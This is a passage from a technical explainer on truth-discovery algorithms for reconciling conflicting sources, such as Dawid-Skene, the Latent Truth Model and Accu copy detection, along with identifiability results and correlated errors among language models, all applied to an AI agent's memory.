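Suppose one channel's travel times are typically off by 5 minutes and another's by 15. Their weights are 1/25 and 1/225, so the first counts nine times as much as the second. If the first channel gives 90 minutes for a journey and the second gives 120, the estimate is 93 minutes. As in Dawid-Skene, a source that happened to match every estimate would get an infinite weight. The prior beliefs in Zhao and Han's Bayesian model can prevent this.

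The model centres the bell curve on the truth, so it has no term for a constant bias. A channel that always adds 20 minutes would get a large variance and a low weight, although an agent that knew about the bias could subtract 20 minutes and get an exact answer.

In the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, the Gaussian Truth Model's average error on numerical stock data, adjusted for the spread of the values, was 3.43. The error was 3.93 for the median, 7.19 for the mean and 2.64 for CRH, which had an advantage because it could also use categorical data to estimate the sources' reliability. On weather data, the Gaussian Truth Model was no better than the simple mean.

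### Facts with several true values

A film has many actors and a meeting has many participants. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues designed the Latent Truth Model for such facts. It turns each candidate value into its own yes/no question, such as whether a certain actor was in a film. They illustrate the problem with the cast of a Harry Potter film:

| Actor | IMDB | Netflix | BadSource.com | In the film? |
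|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Radcliffe | listed | listed | listed | yes |
| Emma Watson | listed | not listed | listed | yes |
| Rupert Grint | listed | not listed | not listed | yes |
| Johnny Depp | not listed | not listed | listed | no |

Only one source lists Grint and only one lists Depp, so counting supporters cannot separate them. The model therefore also uses omissions. If a source lists some of a film's cast but leaves out an actor, the model counts this as a claim that the actor was not in the film. It counts no claim from a source that lists none of the cast.

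The strength of this evidence depends on how complete the source's lists usually are. The model estimates each source's sensitivity, the probability that it lists a true value, and its specificity, the probability that it leaves out a false one. These correspond to the two rows of a yes/no confusion matrix, so the model is closely related to Dawid-Skene.

Suppose that IMDB has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, Netflix has 0.35 and 0.95, and BadSource.com has 0.65 and 0.5. To judge Grint, divide the probability of what each source did if he was in the film by its probability if he was not, and multiply the results:

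(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.65 ÷ 0.95) × (0.35 ÷ 0.5) = 4.3

For Depp the calculation is

(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.65 ÷ 0.95) × (0.65 ÷ 0.5) = 0.10

If each actor was equally likely beforehand to be in the film or not, the probability of having been in it is 81% for Grint and 9% for Depp. Netflix's omissions hardly affect these results because its lists are so often incomplete, but IMDB's omission of Depp greatly lowers the probability that he was in the film.

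The model estimates which values are true by sampling. The program first marks every value true or false at random. It then goes through the values one at a time, computes the probability that each is true from the sources' records on all the other values, and marks it true with that probability or false otherwise. After many passes, the estimated probability that a value is true is the share of passes that marked it true.

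Like Dawid-Skene, the model can fit the data well even with all the answers reversed. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues prevent this with a strong prior that sources rarely list false values. For the bookshops, this prior amounts to 1,000 imaginary cases per source of correctly leaving out a false value, and 10 of listing one. The prior for sensitivity is neutral, since they expected omissions to be common.

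The model was right about 99.5% of the book authors, compared with 88.0% for voting. On film directors, it scored 89.2%, compared with 82.1% for voting and 85.2% for the best earlier method. When the researchers removed the negative claims, the model accepted every value, so its success depended on treating omissions as evidence. Waguih and Berti-Équille later got a much worse result on the books, with the model showing the lowest precision of the methods they tested. They used imaginary counts that were all below one, which may explain part of the difference.

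An office assistant could use the model to work out who took part in a meeting. But if its memory system dropped a name while summarising an e-mail, the model would treat the omission as the sender's claim that the person did not take part. The assistant should therefore count an omission as evidence only if it kept the sender's complete list.

An agent's memory keeps growing, and refitting the model after every new claim would be wasteful. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues estimated the sources' sensitivity and specificity once, then applied them to new books and films in a single step, and this was as accurate as running the full model. *Conflicts to Harmony* (2016) likewise extends CRH to streaming data.

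### Three families and their assumptions

Li and colleagues' survey divides truth discovery methods into three families. One is iterative scoring methods, such as TruthFinder and Investment, which start from formulas for trust and confidence. In Investment, each source divides its trust equally among its claims. A value's score is the total trust invested in it, raised to the power of 1.2, and each source gets back a share of that score in proportion to what it invested. The exponent favours popular values, since doubling the investment multiplies the score by 2.3.

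Optimization methods, such as CRH, start from a quantity to minimize and derive their scoring formulas from it. Probabilistic models, such as Dawid-Skene, the Gaussian Truth Model and the Latent Truth Model, describe how the truth and the sources' errors produce the claims. They then use EM or sampling to infer the truth and the sources' reliability from the claims.

| Method | Facts it suits | What it estimates about a source | True values per fact |
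|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | one list of possible values for all facts | confusion matrix | one |
| TruthFinder | names, lists and other values | trust | one |
| CRH | categories and numbers | weight | one |
| Gaussian Truth Model | numbers | variance | one |
| Latent Truth Model | facts with several true values | sensitivity and specificity | any number |

The iterative, optimisation and probabilistic families have much in common. All of them usually alternate between estimating truths and estimating reliability, and Li and colleagues note that iterative methods can be rewritten as optimisation or probabilistic ones. CRH with squared differences computes the truth as a weighted mean, as the simple Gaussian formula does. Facts with several true values don't require a probabilistic model, since *MTruths* treats finding them as an optimisation problem.

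For an agent, the main practical difference is that a probabilistic model outputs probabilities, which the agent could use to decide when to ask its user, as long as the model's assumptions roughly hold. TruthFinder's confidence scores are unsuitable for this, as the example of the trade fair's two opening days showed. Optimisation methods make it easy to choose a different loss for each type of data. Both approaches can include outside knowledge, as a constraint in an optimisation method and as a prior in a probabilistic model.

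The newer methods drop Dawid-Skene's fixed list of values, and all except the Latent Truth Model also drop its separate error rates for different true values. They still assume that sources err independently. TruthFinder's damping only weakens this assumption, by reducing all scores alike. In their basic forms, the methods also assume that a source is equally reliable about every fact. They need sources that are mostly right, because they start from something close to a majority vote or, in the Latent Truth Model's case, from a favourable prior.

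### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested these ideas on data that most people would expect to be clean. They collected information on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011 and 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. Not counting small differences, the sites disagreed on 83% of the stock items and 39% of the flight items. One stock site had stopped updating its data weeks earlier, but without it the sites still disagreed on 63% of the stock items.

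Many of these conflicts came from different definitions rather than errors. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, definitions accounted for nearly half of the stock conflicts, such as whether a dividend was per quarter or per year. Some flight sites gave the take-off time as the departure time, while most gave the time of leaving the gate. An agent would have to separate such cases into different facts before counting them against a channel.

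The table gives the share of values that some of the methods got right on one day.

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Investment | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| AccuFormatAttr | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| AccuCopy | 89.2% | 94.3% |

The last two methods, AccuFormatAttr and AccuCopy, belong to the Accu family, which uses the same voting weight as the version of Dawid-Skene with one accuracy per source and several possible values. AccuFormatAttr adds support between similar values and estimates a separate accuracy for each type of information, such as prices or trading volumes. AccuCopy reduces the weight of claims that a source probably copied.

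On stocks, the best method improved on majority voting by 2.2 percentage points, and the best single website would have done equally well. On flights, the best method, AccuCopy, improved on voting by 7.9 points and corrected about half of voting's mistakes. But AccuCopy did worse than voting on stocks, because it wrongly classified many sites with similar and nearly correct numbers as copiers. Over a full month of data, the best method for each data set stayed the same.

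TruthFinder did worse than voting on flights because groups of inaccurate sites shared the same data. Their claims got many votes, so these sites gained trust and the sites that were right lost it. When Li, Dong and colleagues supplied trust scores measured against known answers, TruthFinder rose from 79.3% to 95.7%, and every method beat voting. The problem on flights was therefore how the methods estimated trust, not how they used it in the vote.

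Adding more sites did not always help either. On stocks, most methods did best with only the five best sites and got slightly worse as others were added. The stock results also call for some caution, because the answer key was a majority vote of five popular financial websites. The answer key for flights came from the airlines' own data.

### Twelve methods on five data sets

Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote twelve methods in the same programming language and ran them on five real data sets. A different one had the highest precision each time:

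- on book authors, a method based on EM called MLE
- on flights, Accu, which beat voting by 9.1 percentage points
- on weather, TruthFinder, by 1.4 points
- on city populations, AccuNoDep, a version of Accu that ignores copying, by 3.3 points
- on biographies, 2-Estimates, which also counts votes against a value, by 0.2 points

The best method beat voting by an average of only 3.2 points, and even that overstates the gain to expect in practice, because nobody knows in advance which method will do best. The result on books is also doubtful, because MLE had perfect precision but zero specificity, which is possible only if the reformatted test data contained no false values.

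Most real data sets have few known answers, so Waguih and Berti-Équille also generated 9,120 artificial ones in which they knew every true value. When 80% of the sources were always right, nearly all the methods were close to perfect, and voting did about as well as the rest. When 80% were always wrong and each fact had only a few competing values, most methods were right 10% to 40% of the time, worse than random guessing. With more competing values, the false claims were spread among them, and some methods regained accuracy.

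The answer key for the weather data covered 74% of the values, but the keys for the other four real data sets were small. The books key covered 8% and the biographies key less than 0.1%. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) reports that such sparse answer keys bias comparisons between methods, so small differences in the rankings may mean little. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues also conclude that no single method suits every case, and suggest combining several.

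An agent would have to choose both a method and its settings. Waguih and Berti-Équille tuned every method on the books data set and found that the settings that worked best there were not the best on other data. They could tell because they had known answers for each data set, but an agent without known answers for its own memory would not notice that its settings were wrong.

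## When does agreement between sources reveal the truth?

On the flight data, every method beat majority voting when given correct trust scores. An agent has no such scores and must estimate them from how often its sources agree. This works only if the scores are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely. For yes/no facts, simple algebra shows when this holds.

### Why three sources can be enough and two cannot

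A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1. When two sources report on the same fact, the product of their answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Averaged over many facts, this product gives c, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Two sources that agree on 74% of facts have c = 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

Now give each source a score a = 2p − 1, where p is its accuracy. A source that is always right scores 1, one that guesses scores 0 and one that is always wrong scores −1. The score is also the source's average answer when the truth is yes, and −a is its average answer when the truth is no. If the errors of sources 1 and 2 are independent, the average product of their answers is a₁ × a₂ in the first case and (−a₁) × (−a₂) in the second, which is the same number. So

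c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

The agent can measure c₁₂ without knowing any true values, but this gives it only one equation for two unknowns, the accuracies of the two sources. A c₁₂ of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 80% and 90%, or 100% and 74%. With more facts, the agent could measure c₁₂ more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which pair of accuracies is correct.

A third source adds one unknown and two equations, c₁₃ = a₁ × a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂ × a₃. Combining all three gives

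a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃

If the third source agrees with the first on 66% of facts and with the second on 62%, then c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. The first source's squared score is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so its score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the second and third sources' scores, 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, used this formula to build a method that needs no repeated rounds. For each source, it picks the other two whose answers are most strongly correlated, because dividing by a c₂₃ near zero would magnify small errors. They prove that the scores are identifiable if at least three sources do something other than guess and the scores add up to more than zero. If the third source guesses, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both zero, so the formula becomes 0 ÷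 0 and the agent in effect has only two sources.

The formula also works for facts with K possible values if all wrong values are equally likely. In that case, Zhang and colleagues replace a with p − 1/K. For names or dates, K is so large that independent errors almost never coincide, so two sources agree with a probability of about p₁ × p₂. Agreement rates of 72%, 63% and 56% then give p₁² = 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the first source's accuracy is again 90%.

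Estimating full confusion matrices also requires at least three sources. For yes/no facts, each source has two error rates, and the share of facts whose answer is yes is also unknown, so three sources give seven unknowns. Their answers can form eight patterns, and because the frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, they provide seven independent measurements. With two sources, there are five unknowns but only three independent measurements.

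Three sources give exactly as many measurements as unknowns, so they can't be used to test the assumption of independence. With a fourth source, c₁₂ × c₃₄, c₁₃ × c₂₄ and c₁₄ × c₂₃ should all be equal in the one-accuracy model, since each is the product of the same four scores. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong.

### What more data cannot settle

0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. If the first source scores −0.8, the other two must score −0.6 and −0.4, and every agreement rate stays the same. This is the reversed solution that fitted the ten-fact example equally well.

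Agreement does sort the sources into two groups. If the third source were usually wrong, c₁₃ and c₂₃ would be negative, and the agent could separate it from the first two. To decide which group is usually right, the agent must again assume that sources are right more than half the time on average, which makes the sum of the scores positive. In the example, a₁ times the sum of all three scores equals a₁² + c₁₂ + c₁₃ = 0.64 + 0.48 + 0.32 = 1.44. This product is positive, so if the sum is positive, a₁ must be positive too.

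Confusion matrices with more values allow more relabellings. With four grades, the true grades can be named in 24 ways that all fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues choose between them by assuming that in each of their three groups of sources, the correct value is on average more common than any particular wrong one. A group may contain bad sources as long as the good ones make up for them.

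Such assumptions don't help when the sources share an error. Suppose three channels all take their yes/no answers from the same old staff directory and copy it correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, so the formula returns the same three accuracies. But these measure how accurately each channel copies the directory. If the directory is right about 60% of the facts, the best channel is right only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. A fourth channel that copied the directory would also pass the test for independence, because the channels' copying errors are independent given the directory's answer. The method therefore recovers the directory's answers, and the claims alone can't be used to tell whether those answers are true.

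### How many facts it takes

The formula assumes exact agreement rates, which an agent must estimate from the facts that two sources share. With n shared facts, the estimate of c has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√( (1 − c²) ÷ n )

For c = 0.24 and ten shared facts, this is 0.31, which is larger than c itself. About one time in three, two sources with a true agreement rate of 62% will agree on five or fewer facts out of ten. The estimated c₂₃ is then zero or negative, so applying the formula means dividing by zero or, if the other two estimates are positive, taking the square root of a negative number.

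With 100 facts that all three sources report on, the first source's estimated accuracy of 90% has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points. With 1,000 facts, the standard error is about 2.5 points. If the agent knew the true values, 100 facts would give a standard error of 3 points, so in this example an agent that doesn't know them needs about seven times as many facts for the same precision.

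Few facts in a typical memory have several sources. Bonald and Combes prove a lower limit on the number of facts any method needs to estimate source reliability. If each source reports on a share α of the facts, the limit grows in proportion to 1/α², because two sources share only α² of the facts. For example, if each source covers a random tenth of the facts, the memory must hold 10,000 facts for every pair of sources to share about 100. The limit also grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/a, where a measures how far the useful sources are from guessing, so halving a raises the limit about sixteenfold.

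Li and colleagues warn that removing facts on which sources don't conflict before running a method, as researchers sometimes do, affects the reliability estimates. In the three-source example, all three sources agree on 51% of the facts. If these are removed, exactly one pair agrees on each remaining fact, and the pairs' agreement rates fall to 47%, 31% and 22%. All three values of c are then negative, so a₁² is negative and no set of accuracies fits. A memory system that merges matching claims into one record, and keeps separate records only for conflicts, would have the same effect unless it also kept a count of which sources agreed.

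### What the theorems promise

EM and its relatives combine all the sources at once, so they can use sparse data better than a formula for three. Zhang and colleagues prove that after their special start, a single round of EM gets every fact right with high probability, given enough sources and facts. Besides independent errors, they assume that every possible value occurs, that some sources can distinguish each pair of values, and that the average confusion matrices of the three groups can be inverted. The proof may require a very large number of facts. In the one-accuracy version, the required number grows with the sixth power of 1/κ, where κ is the third-best source's distance from guessing, so halving that distance multiplies the number by 64. Fewer facts may be enough in practice.

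Gao and Zhou prove that if all n sources are 80% accurate, the share of values that remain wrong is at most 4^(−0.3n), which is 0.02% for twenty sources. They also prove that no method can improve on the general form of this bound by more than a constant factor in the exponent. But the theorem requires many more facts than sources, at least about 3,200 for twenty sources, and their starting point requires unequal shares of yes and no. The bound is also of little use to an agent with five channels. Even if it applied to so few, it would be 12.5%, while a plain majority vote among five independent, 80%-accurate sources is wrong only 5.8% of the time.

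Gao and Zhou also describe a case where a source's accuracy varies from fact to fact. Half the sources are 80% accurate on common questions and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. Dawid-Skene estimates its weights mainly from the common questions, so on rare questions it gives more weight to the sources that are guessing. A majority vote gets both kinds right if there are enough sources.

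*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* gives error bounds for majority voting and weighted voting with several possible values. The bounds hold for any number of sources and facts if the Dawid-Skene model is correct. From them the paper derives a simple method that alternates between taking a weighted vote and resetting each source's weight to K × p − 1. For yes/no facts this weight is the score a. It is nearly proportional to the log-odds weight for sources close to guessing, but a source with a perfect record gets a weight of 1 instead of infinity. The guarantee covers only the method's first round, but in the paper's experiments the method was about as accurate as the best alternatives and around a hundred times faster.

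Results on real data are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested EM on five sets of crowdsourced labels, and it beat majority voting on all of them. On web search results, the error fell from 26.9% to 15.9%. Starting EM from an ordinary majority vote instead of their special starting point changed the error by at most about one percentage point. Bonald and Combes tested seven methods on six data sets and found clear gains over majority voting on only two of the sets. On a set of 800 questions about whether one sentence implies another, majority voting was wrong 10% of the time and their own method 38%. Another method was wrong 89% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it nearly as accurate as majority voting. Bonald and Combes had already removed everyone who gave fewer than ten labels, because otherwise no method consistently matched majority voting.

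The two papers also report different error rates for the same method on the same bird photographs. EM with the special start was wrong 10% of the time in one paper and 28% in the other, so implementation details probably matter as much as the theorems.

### Reasonable requirements that conflict

The theorems assume a particular process that generates errors. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, instead list properties that any sensible method should have, and check which of them can hold together. Four are central:

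- Coherence: a source whose claims are more believable ranks as more trustworthy, and a value whose supporters are more trustworthy ranks as more believable.
- Symmetry: renaming the sources, values or facts changes nothing.
- Monotonicity: extra support for a value makes it rank above any value it was tied with.
- Independence: the ranking of the values for one fact depends only on the claims about that fact.

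No method can satisfy independence, symmetry, monotonicity and coherence together, as a small example proves. The calendar lists Leeds as the city of a client's head office, and the user says York. The calendar also lists Marsh as the supplier's contact person, while the user and two other channels say Osei. Independence and symmetry require Leeds and York to tie, because each has one supporter. Monotonicity requires Osei to be more believable than Marsh. Since the user's claim ties with the calendar's on the first question and is more believable on the second, coherence makes the user more trustworthy than the calendar. Coherence then makes York more believable than Leeds, which contradicts the tie.

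Singleton and Booth conclude that independence should be dropped. Majority voting satisfies it but violates coherence, and the purpose of truth discovery is to let a channel's record on one fact affect its weight on another. They replace independence with the weaker requirement that claims should not affect each other's ranking if no chain of shared sources and facts connects them.

Sums, a well-known method, fails even this weaker requirement. In Sums, a source's trust is the sum of its values' scores, and a value's score is the sum of its supporters' trust. After each round, Sums divides all scores by the largest one. Suppose the sources in one group all make the same long list of claims, and every other source makes at most half as many claims, each with at most half as many supporters. The scores outside the group then at least halve every round and converge to zero. An agent that used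 Sums might lose all its rankings for family matters because several work channels reported the same hundred meetings. Sums also violates monotonicity, because an extra supporter cannot raise a value's score if that score is converging to zero.

Singleton and Booth repair Sums by leaving out the division and keeping only the rankings, which stop changing after a finite number of rounds. The new version satisfies coherence, symmetry and the weaker form of independence, and they conjecture that it also satisfies monotonicity. But it rewards sources for making more claims, even unsupported ones. If two sources each make one claim that no other source supports, the claims tie. If one of the sources then adds a second unsupported claim, its first claim ranks above the other source's claim.

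Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't make a method accurate. The axioms also assume that sources are honest and act independently. Dawid-Skene breaks monotonicity whenever it gives a source a negative weight, which is appropriate if that source is usually wrong.

### What a few known answers add

An anchor is a fact whose true value the agent learns independently of the sources being judged. For example, the assistant may learn that the budget review starts at 10:00 because the video call opens then. EM can use an anchor with only a small change to the E-step, which fixes the probability of the anchor's true value at 1. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery* (Broelemann, Gottron and Kasneci, 2018) describes a family of methods that start from known truths in this way.

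It takes very few anchors to rule out the reversed solution. If the three sources with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% are all right about an anchor, their answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the correct solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the reversed one. That single anchor favours the correct solution by 84 to 1. An anchor on which only the best source was wrong gives almost no evidence, so an agent should have several. If there are four possible grades, the agent needs anchors for at least three of them to rule out all the relabellings.

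Measuring a source's accuracy from anchors alone takes more of them. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with ten anchors and 3 with a hundred. But the same anchor can help measure every source that reported on that fact.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many control questions, whose answers are already known, to give to workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker has an unknown constant bias and can answer only a limited number of questions, so each control leaves room for one fewer real question. If a worker answers ℓ questions and k of them are controls, the error left in the bias estimate multiplies the variance of each corrected answer by 1 + 1/k, and ℓ − k useful answers remain. The best k minimizes (1 + 1/k) ÷ (ℓ − k), which gives k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, or about the square root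 of ℓ. For 100 questions, that is nine controls. An agent faces a different tradeoff because the claims are already in its memory and only checking them takes extra work, but the calculation suggests that checking a modest number of claims brings most of the benefit when each source's error is as simple as a constant bias.

Detecting shared errors can require many more anchors, because an anchor exposes the old staff directory only if the directory is wrong about that fact. If the directory is wrong 40% of the time, five randomly chosen anchors have a 92% chance of including at least one error. If all the sources share an error on only 5% of facts, the agent needs 59 random anchors for a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. The anchors must also resemble the facts that matter. Meeting times are easy to check, but a channel's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy about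 a supplier's bank details.

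## What goes wrong when sources copy one another?

In the example of ten yes/no facts, Dawid-Skene corrected a wrong majority because channels C, D and E made most of their mistakes on different facts. Now suppose all three make the same mistakes, perhaps because they take their answers from one web page. Each is still right on six of the ten facts, and A and B are still always right.

| Facts | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
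|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 7–10 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

C, D and E now form the majority on every fact, so they score 10 out of 10 in the first count, while A and B score 6 out of 10. With the same smoothing as before, C, D and E get a weight of 2.40 each, and A and B get 0.34 each. On facts 7 to 10, the wrong value has a total weight of 7.19, against 0.67 for the right one. None of the chosen values change, so the procedure stops and accepts the copied values as true.

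A better starting point would not help, because the recorded claims are 837 times as probable under this solution as under the correct one. Even a program that always found the maximum likelihood would get facts 7 to 10 wrong. Li and colleagues describe truth discovery as a way to find "the wisdom of minority". It did that for fact 10 in the original example, but here it makes the agent more confident in the majority's mistakes.

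The agent can at least detect a problem. The test for independence with four sources compares products of agreement scores, which should all be equal if the sources are independent. For A, B, C and D, one product is 1 × 1 = 1 and the other two are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so some sources must depend on others. But A and B always agree with each other, and so do C, D and E, so the test does not show which group contains the copies.

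### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes a method that detects copying and finds the truth at the same time. It illustrates the problem with five sources that list where five database researchers work. Source 1 lists all five correctly. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 made one error in copying.

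| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft | Microsoft | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft | Microsoft | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft | BEA | Washington |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. TruthFinder does too, because it accepts everything that Source 3 lists.

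The method relies on a question usually having one true value but many false ones. A shared mistake suggests that one source copied the other, or that both copied a third, because independent sources that are wrong would usually give different wrong values. Agreement on the true value is only weak evidence of copying, since any two sources that are right have to agree.

We can calculate this with Bayes' rule. Let ε be the probability that a source errs, n the number of possible false values, and c the probability that a copier copies any given value rather than finding it independently. The table gives the probability of each outcome for one fact.

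| Outcome | Independent sources | One source copies |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| Same false value | ε² ÷ n | cε + (1 − c)ε² ÷ n |
| Different values | the remainder, d | (1 − c)d |

Dividing the last column by the middle one gives the factor by which each outcome changes the odds of copying. Dong and colleagues set ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 for online bookshops, so a shared true value multiplies the odds by 1.2, a shared false value multiplies them by 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

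They also started from a 20% probability that any two shops are dependent. If two shops agree on ten books and are right about all of them, that probability rises to 61%. If one of the ten shared values is false, it rises to 99.8%. A yes/no fact has only one false value (n = 1), so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of dependence by just 4.2. Names and dates are therefore much more useful than yes/no answers for detecting copying.

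The next step is to discount the copies. For each value, the program counts its supporters one by one. The first gets a full vote. Every later supporter gets a vote of

(1 − cP₁) × (1 − cP₂) × …

where each P is the probability that this supporter and one of those already counted are dependent. With c = 0.8, three supporters that are almost certainly dependent have 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes between them. The copies keep a small vote because a copier may have checked some values or found them itself.

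The program uses the true values to detect copying and the copying probabilities to find the true values, so it alternates between the two. It has to discount copies starting in the first round. Otherwise the copied values win the first vote, and from then on the copiers appear to share only true values.

In the example of the five researchers, the first round gives a probability of 0.99 that Sources 3, 4 and 5 depend on one another, but also 0.87 for Sources 1 and 2. Google beats Washington by only 1.3 votes to 1.24. Once the program has accepted Google, Sources 1 and 2 no longer appear to share any mistakes, so their probability of dependence drops to 0.18 and Google's lead grows to 1.85 votes to 1.25. The program still gets Carey's employer wrong, because BEA has 1.24 votes and the two other values have one each.

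The full Accu method multiplies each discounted vote by the source's log-odds weight. It gets Carey right as well, and its final accuracy estimates of 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21 are very close to the true figures. Accuracy can also suggest who copied from whom. If the values two sources share are about as accurate as the rest of the first source's data but not the rest of the second's, the second probably copied the first.

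### Where copy detection works and where it fails

Dong and colleagues tested their methods on data from 877 bookshops. They checked the results against 100 books with known authors, counting an author list as right only if it was complete and in the correct order. Majority voting was right for about 71% of the books. Weighting shops by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone raised it to 83%, and Accu, which does both, reached 87%. Also counting similar lists as support for one another brought it to 89%. Being copied did not indicate quality, since a majority vote among the ten most copied shops was right only 58% of the time.

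In simulations where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote. An agent that suspects copying but cannot detect it may therefore be better off without reliability weights. Copy detection can also make the results worse, as it did on the stock prices.

This method also fails on the ten-fact example. In the first round the program has no estimate of which shared values are true, so every agreement multiplies the odds of copying by about 1.4 and every disagreement divides them by 5. A and B agree on all ten facts, as do C, D and E, so all five channels look like copiers. On facts 7 to 10, A and B together have 1.31 votes and C, D and E together have 1.41, so C, D and E win. Later rounds widen the gap, because A and B now appear to share four mistakes.

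The method would succeed if A and B were slightly less accurate. Suppose A alone is wrong about fact 1 and B alone is wrong about fact 2. These two disagreements reduce the probability that A and B are dependent from 86% to 11%, so together they have 1.91 votes on facts 7 to 10, which is enough to win and make every value correct. An agent needs its good channels to make a few separate mistakes, or at least to cover enough facts that other independent channels can confirm them.

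A copier that changes some values is hard to detect because each changed value counts as evidence of independence. Dong and colleagues measured this by taking a simulated set of 25 sources and adding more that all gave the same false value for one fact. When the added sources copied everything else from one of them, even 1,000 were not enough to get the false value accepted. When they copied 80% of their values and filled in the rest at random, about 500 were enough, and when they copied only half, six were enough.

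Accuracy helps a copier as well. Four sources that copied 80% of their values were enough to get one false value accepted when the original was right about everything else, but changing five facts took more than 700 such sources. Colluding attackers can exploit this, and an honest channel that rewrites or adds to what it copies creates the same problem.

### Language models make the same mistakes

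Two channels can share errors even if neither copies from the other. In an agent's memory, a language model may have written the other agent's notes, summarised the e-mails and picked facts out of web pages. If different models tend to misread things in the same way, their claims are not independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another 12,032. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

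Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Replacing weak models with strong ones would reduce the number of mistakes, but a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes would be common to several models.

Independent sources make the same mistake more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This makes a shared mistake weaker evidence of copying. If two independent sources give the same false value 60% of the time when both are wrong, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 7 instead of 400. These shared mistakes still distort the vote, because a method that discounts only copies would give them nearly full weight.

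Checking one model with another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, and those less accurate than the grader scored too high because they shared some of its mistakes. An agent that asks a second model to confirm a claim therefore doesn't gain an anchor, because the second model is not independent of the source it is checking.

### The effective number of votes

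Correlation makes a group of voters worth fewer independent votes than it has members. Suppose that k voters have similar error rates and that φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same facts. If v is the variance of one voter's errors, the variance of the group's average is

v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k

For m independent voters the variance would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

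m = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

C, D and E in the reworked example have φ = 1, so their effective number is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs from the MNLI data set implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority choice of 100 people. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five models already gave 1.96 votes, and adding more models with the same average φ could not raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

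The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8% and far below the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent models with the same error rates. On two other sets of questions about sentences, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though you need known answers to identify that model.

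Dawid-Skene did not solve the problem. On MNLI it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote. It beat the vote by 0.8 points on one other data set and roughly matched it on the remaining two. Even weights based on known answers reached only 72.2% on MNLI. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem either, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

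Some of this may be due to the questions, because people disagree about many of the sentence pairs. For those pairs, the majority answer from 100 people is a doubtful answer key. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also simulated models whose errors were independent within each of three levels of difficulty, and this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy. The panel included models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4o, so the exact figures may have changed.

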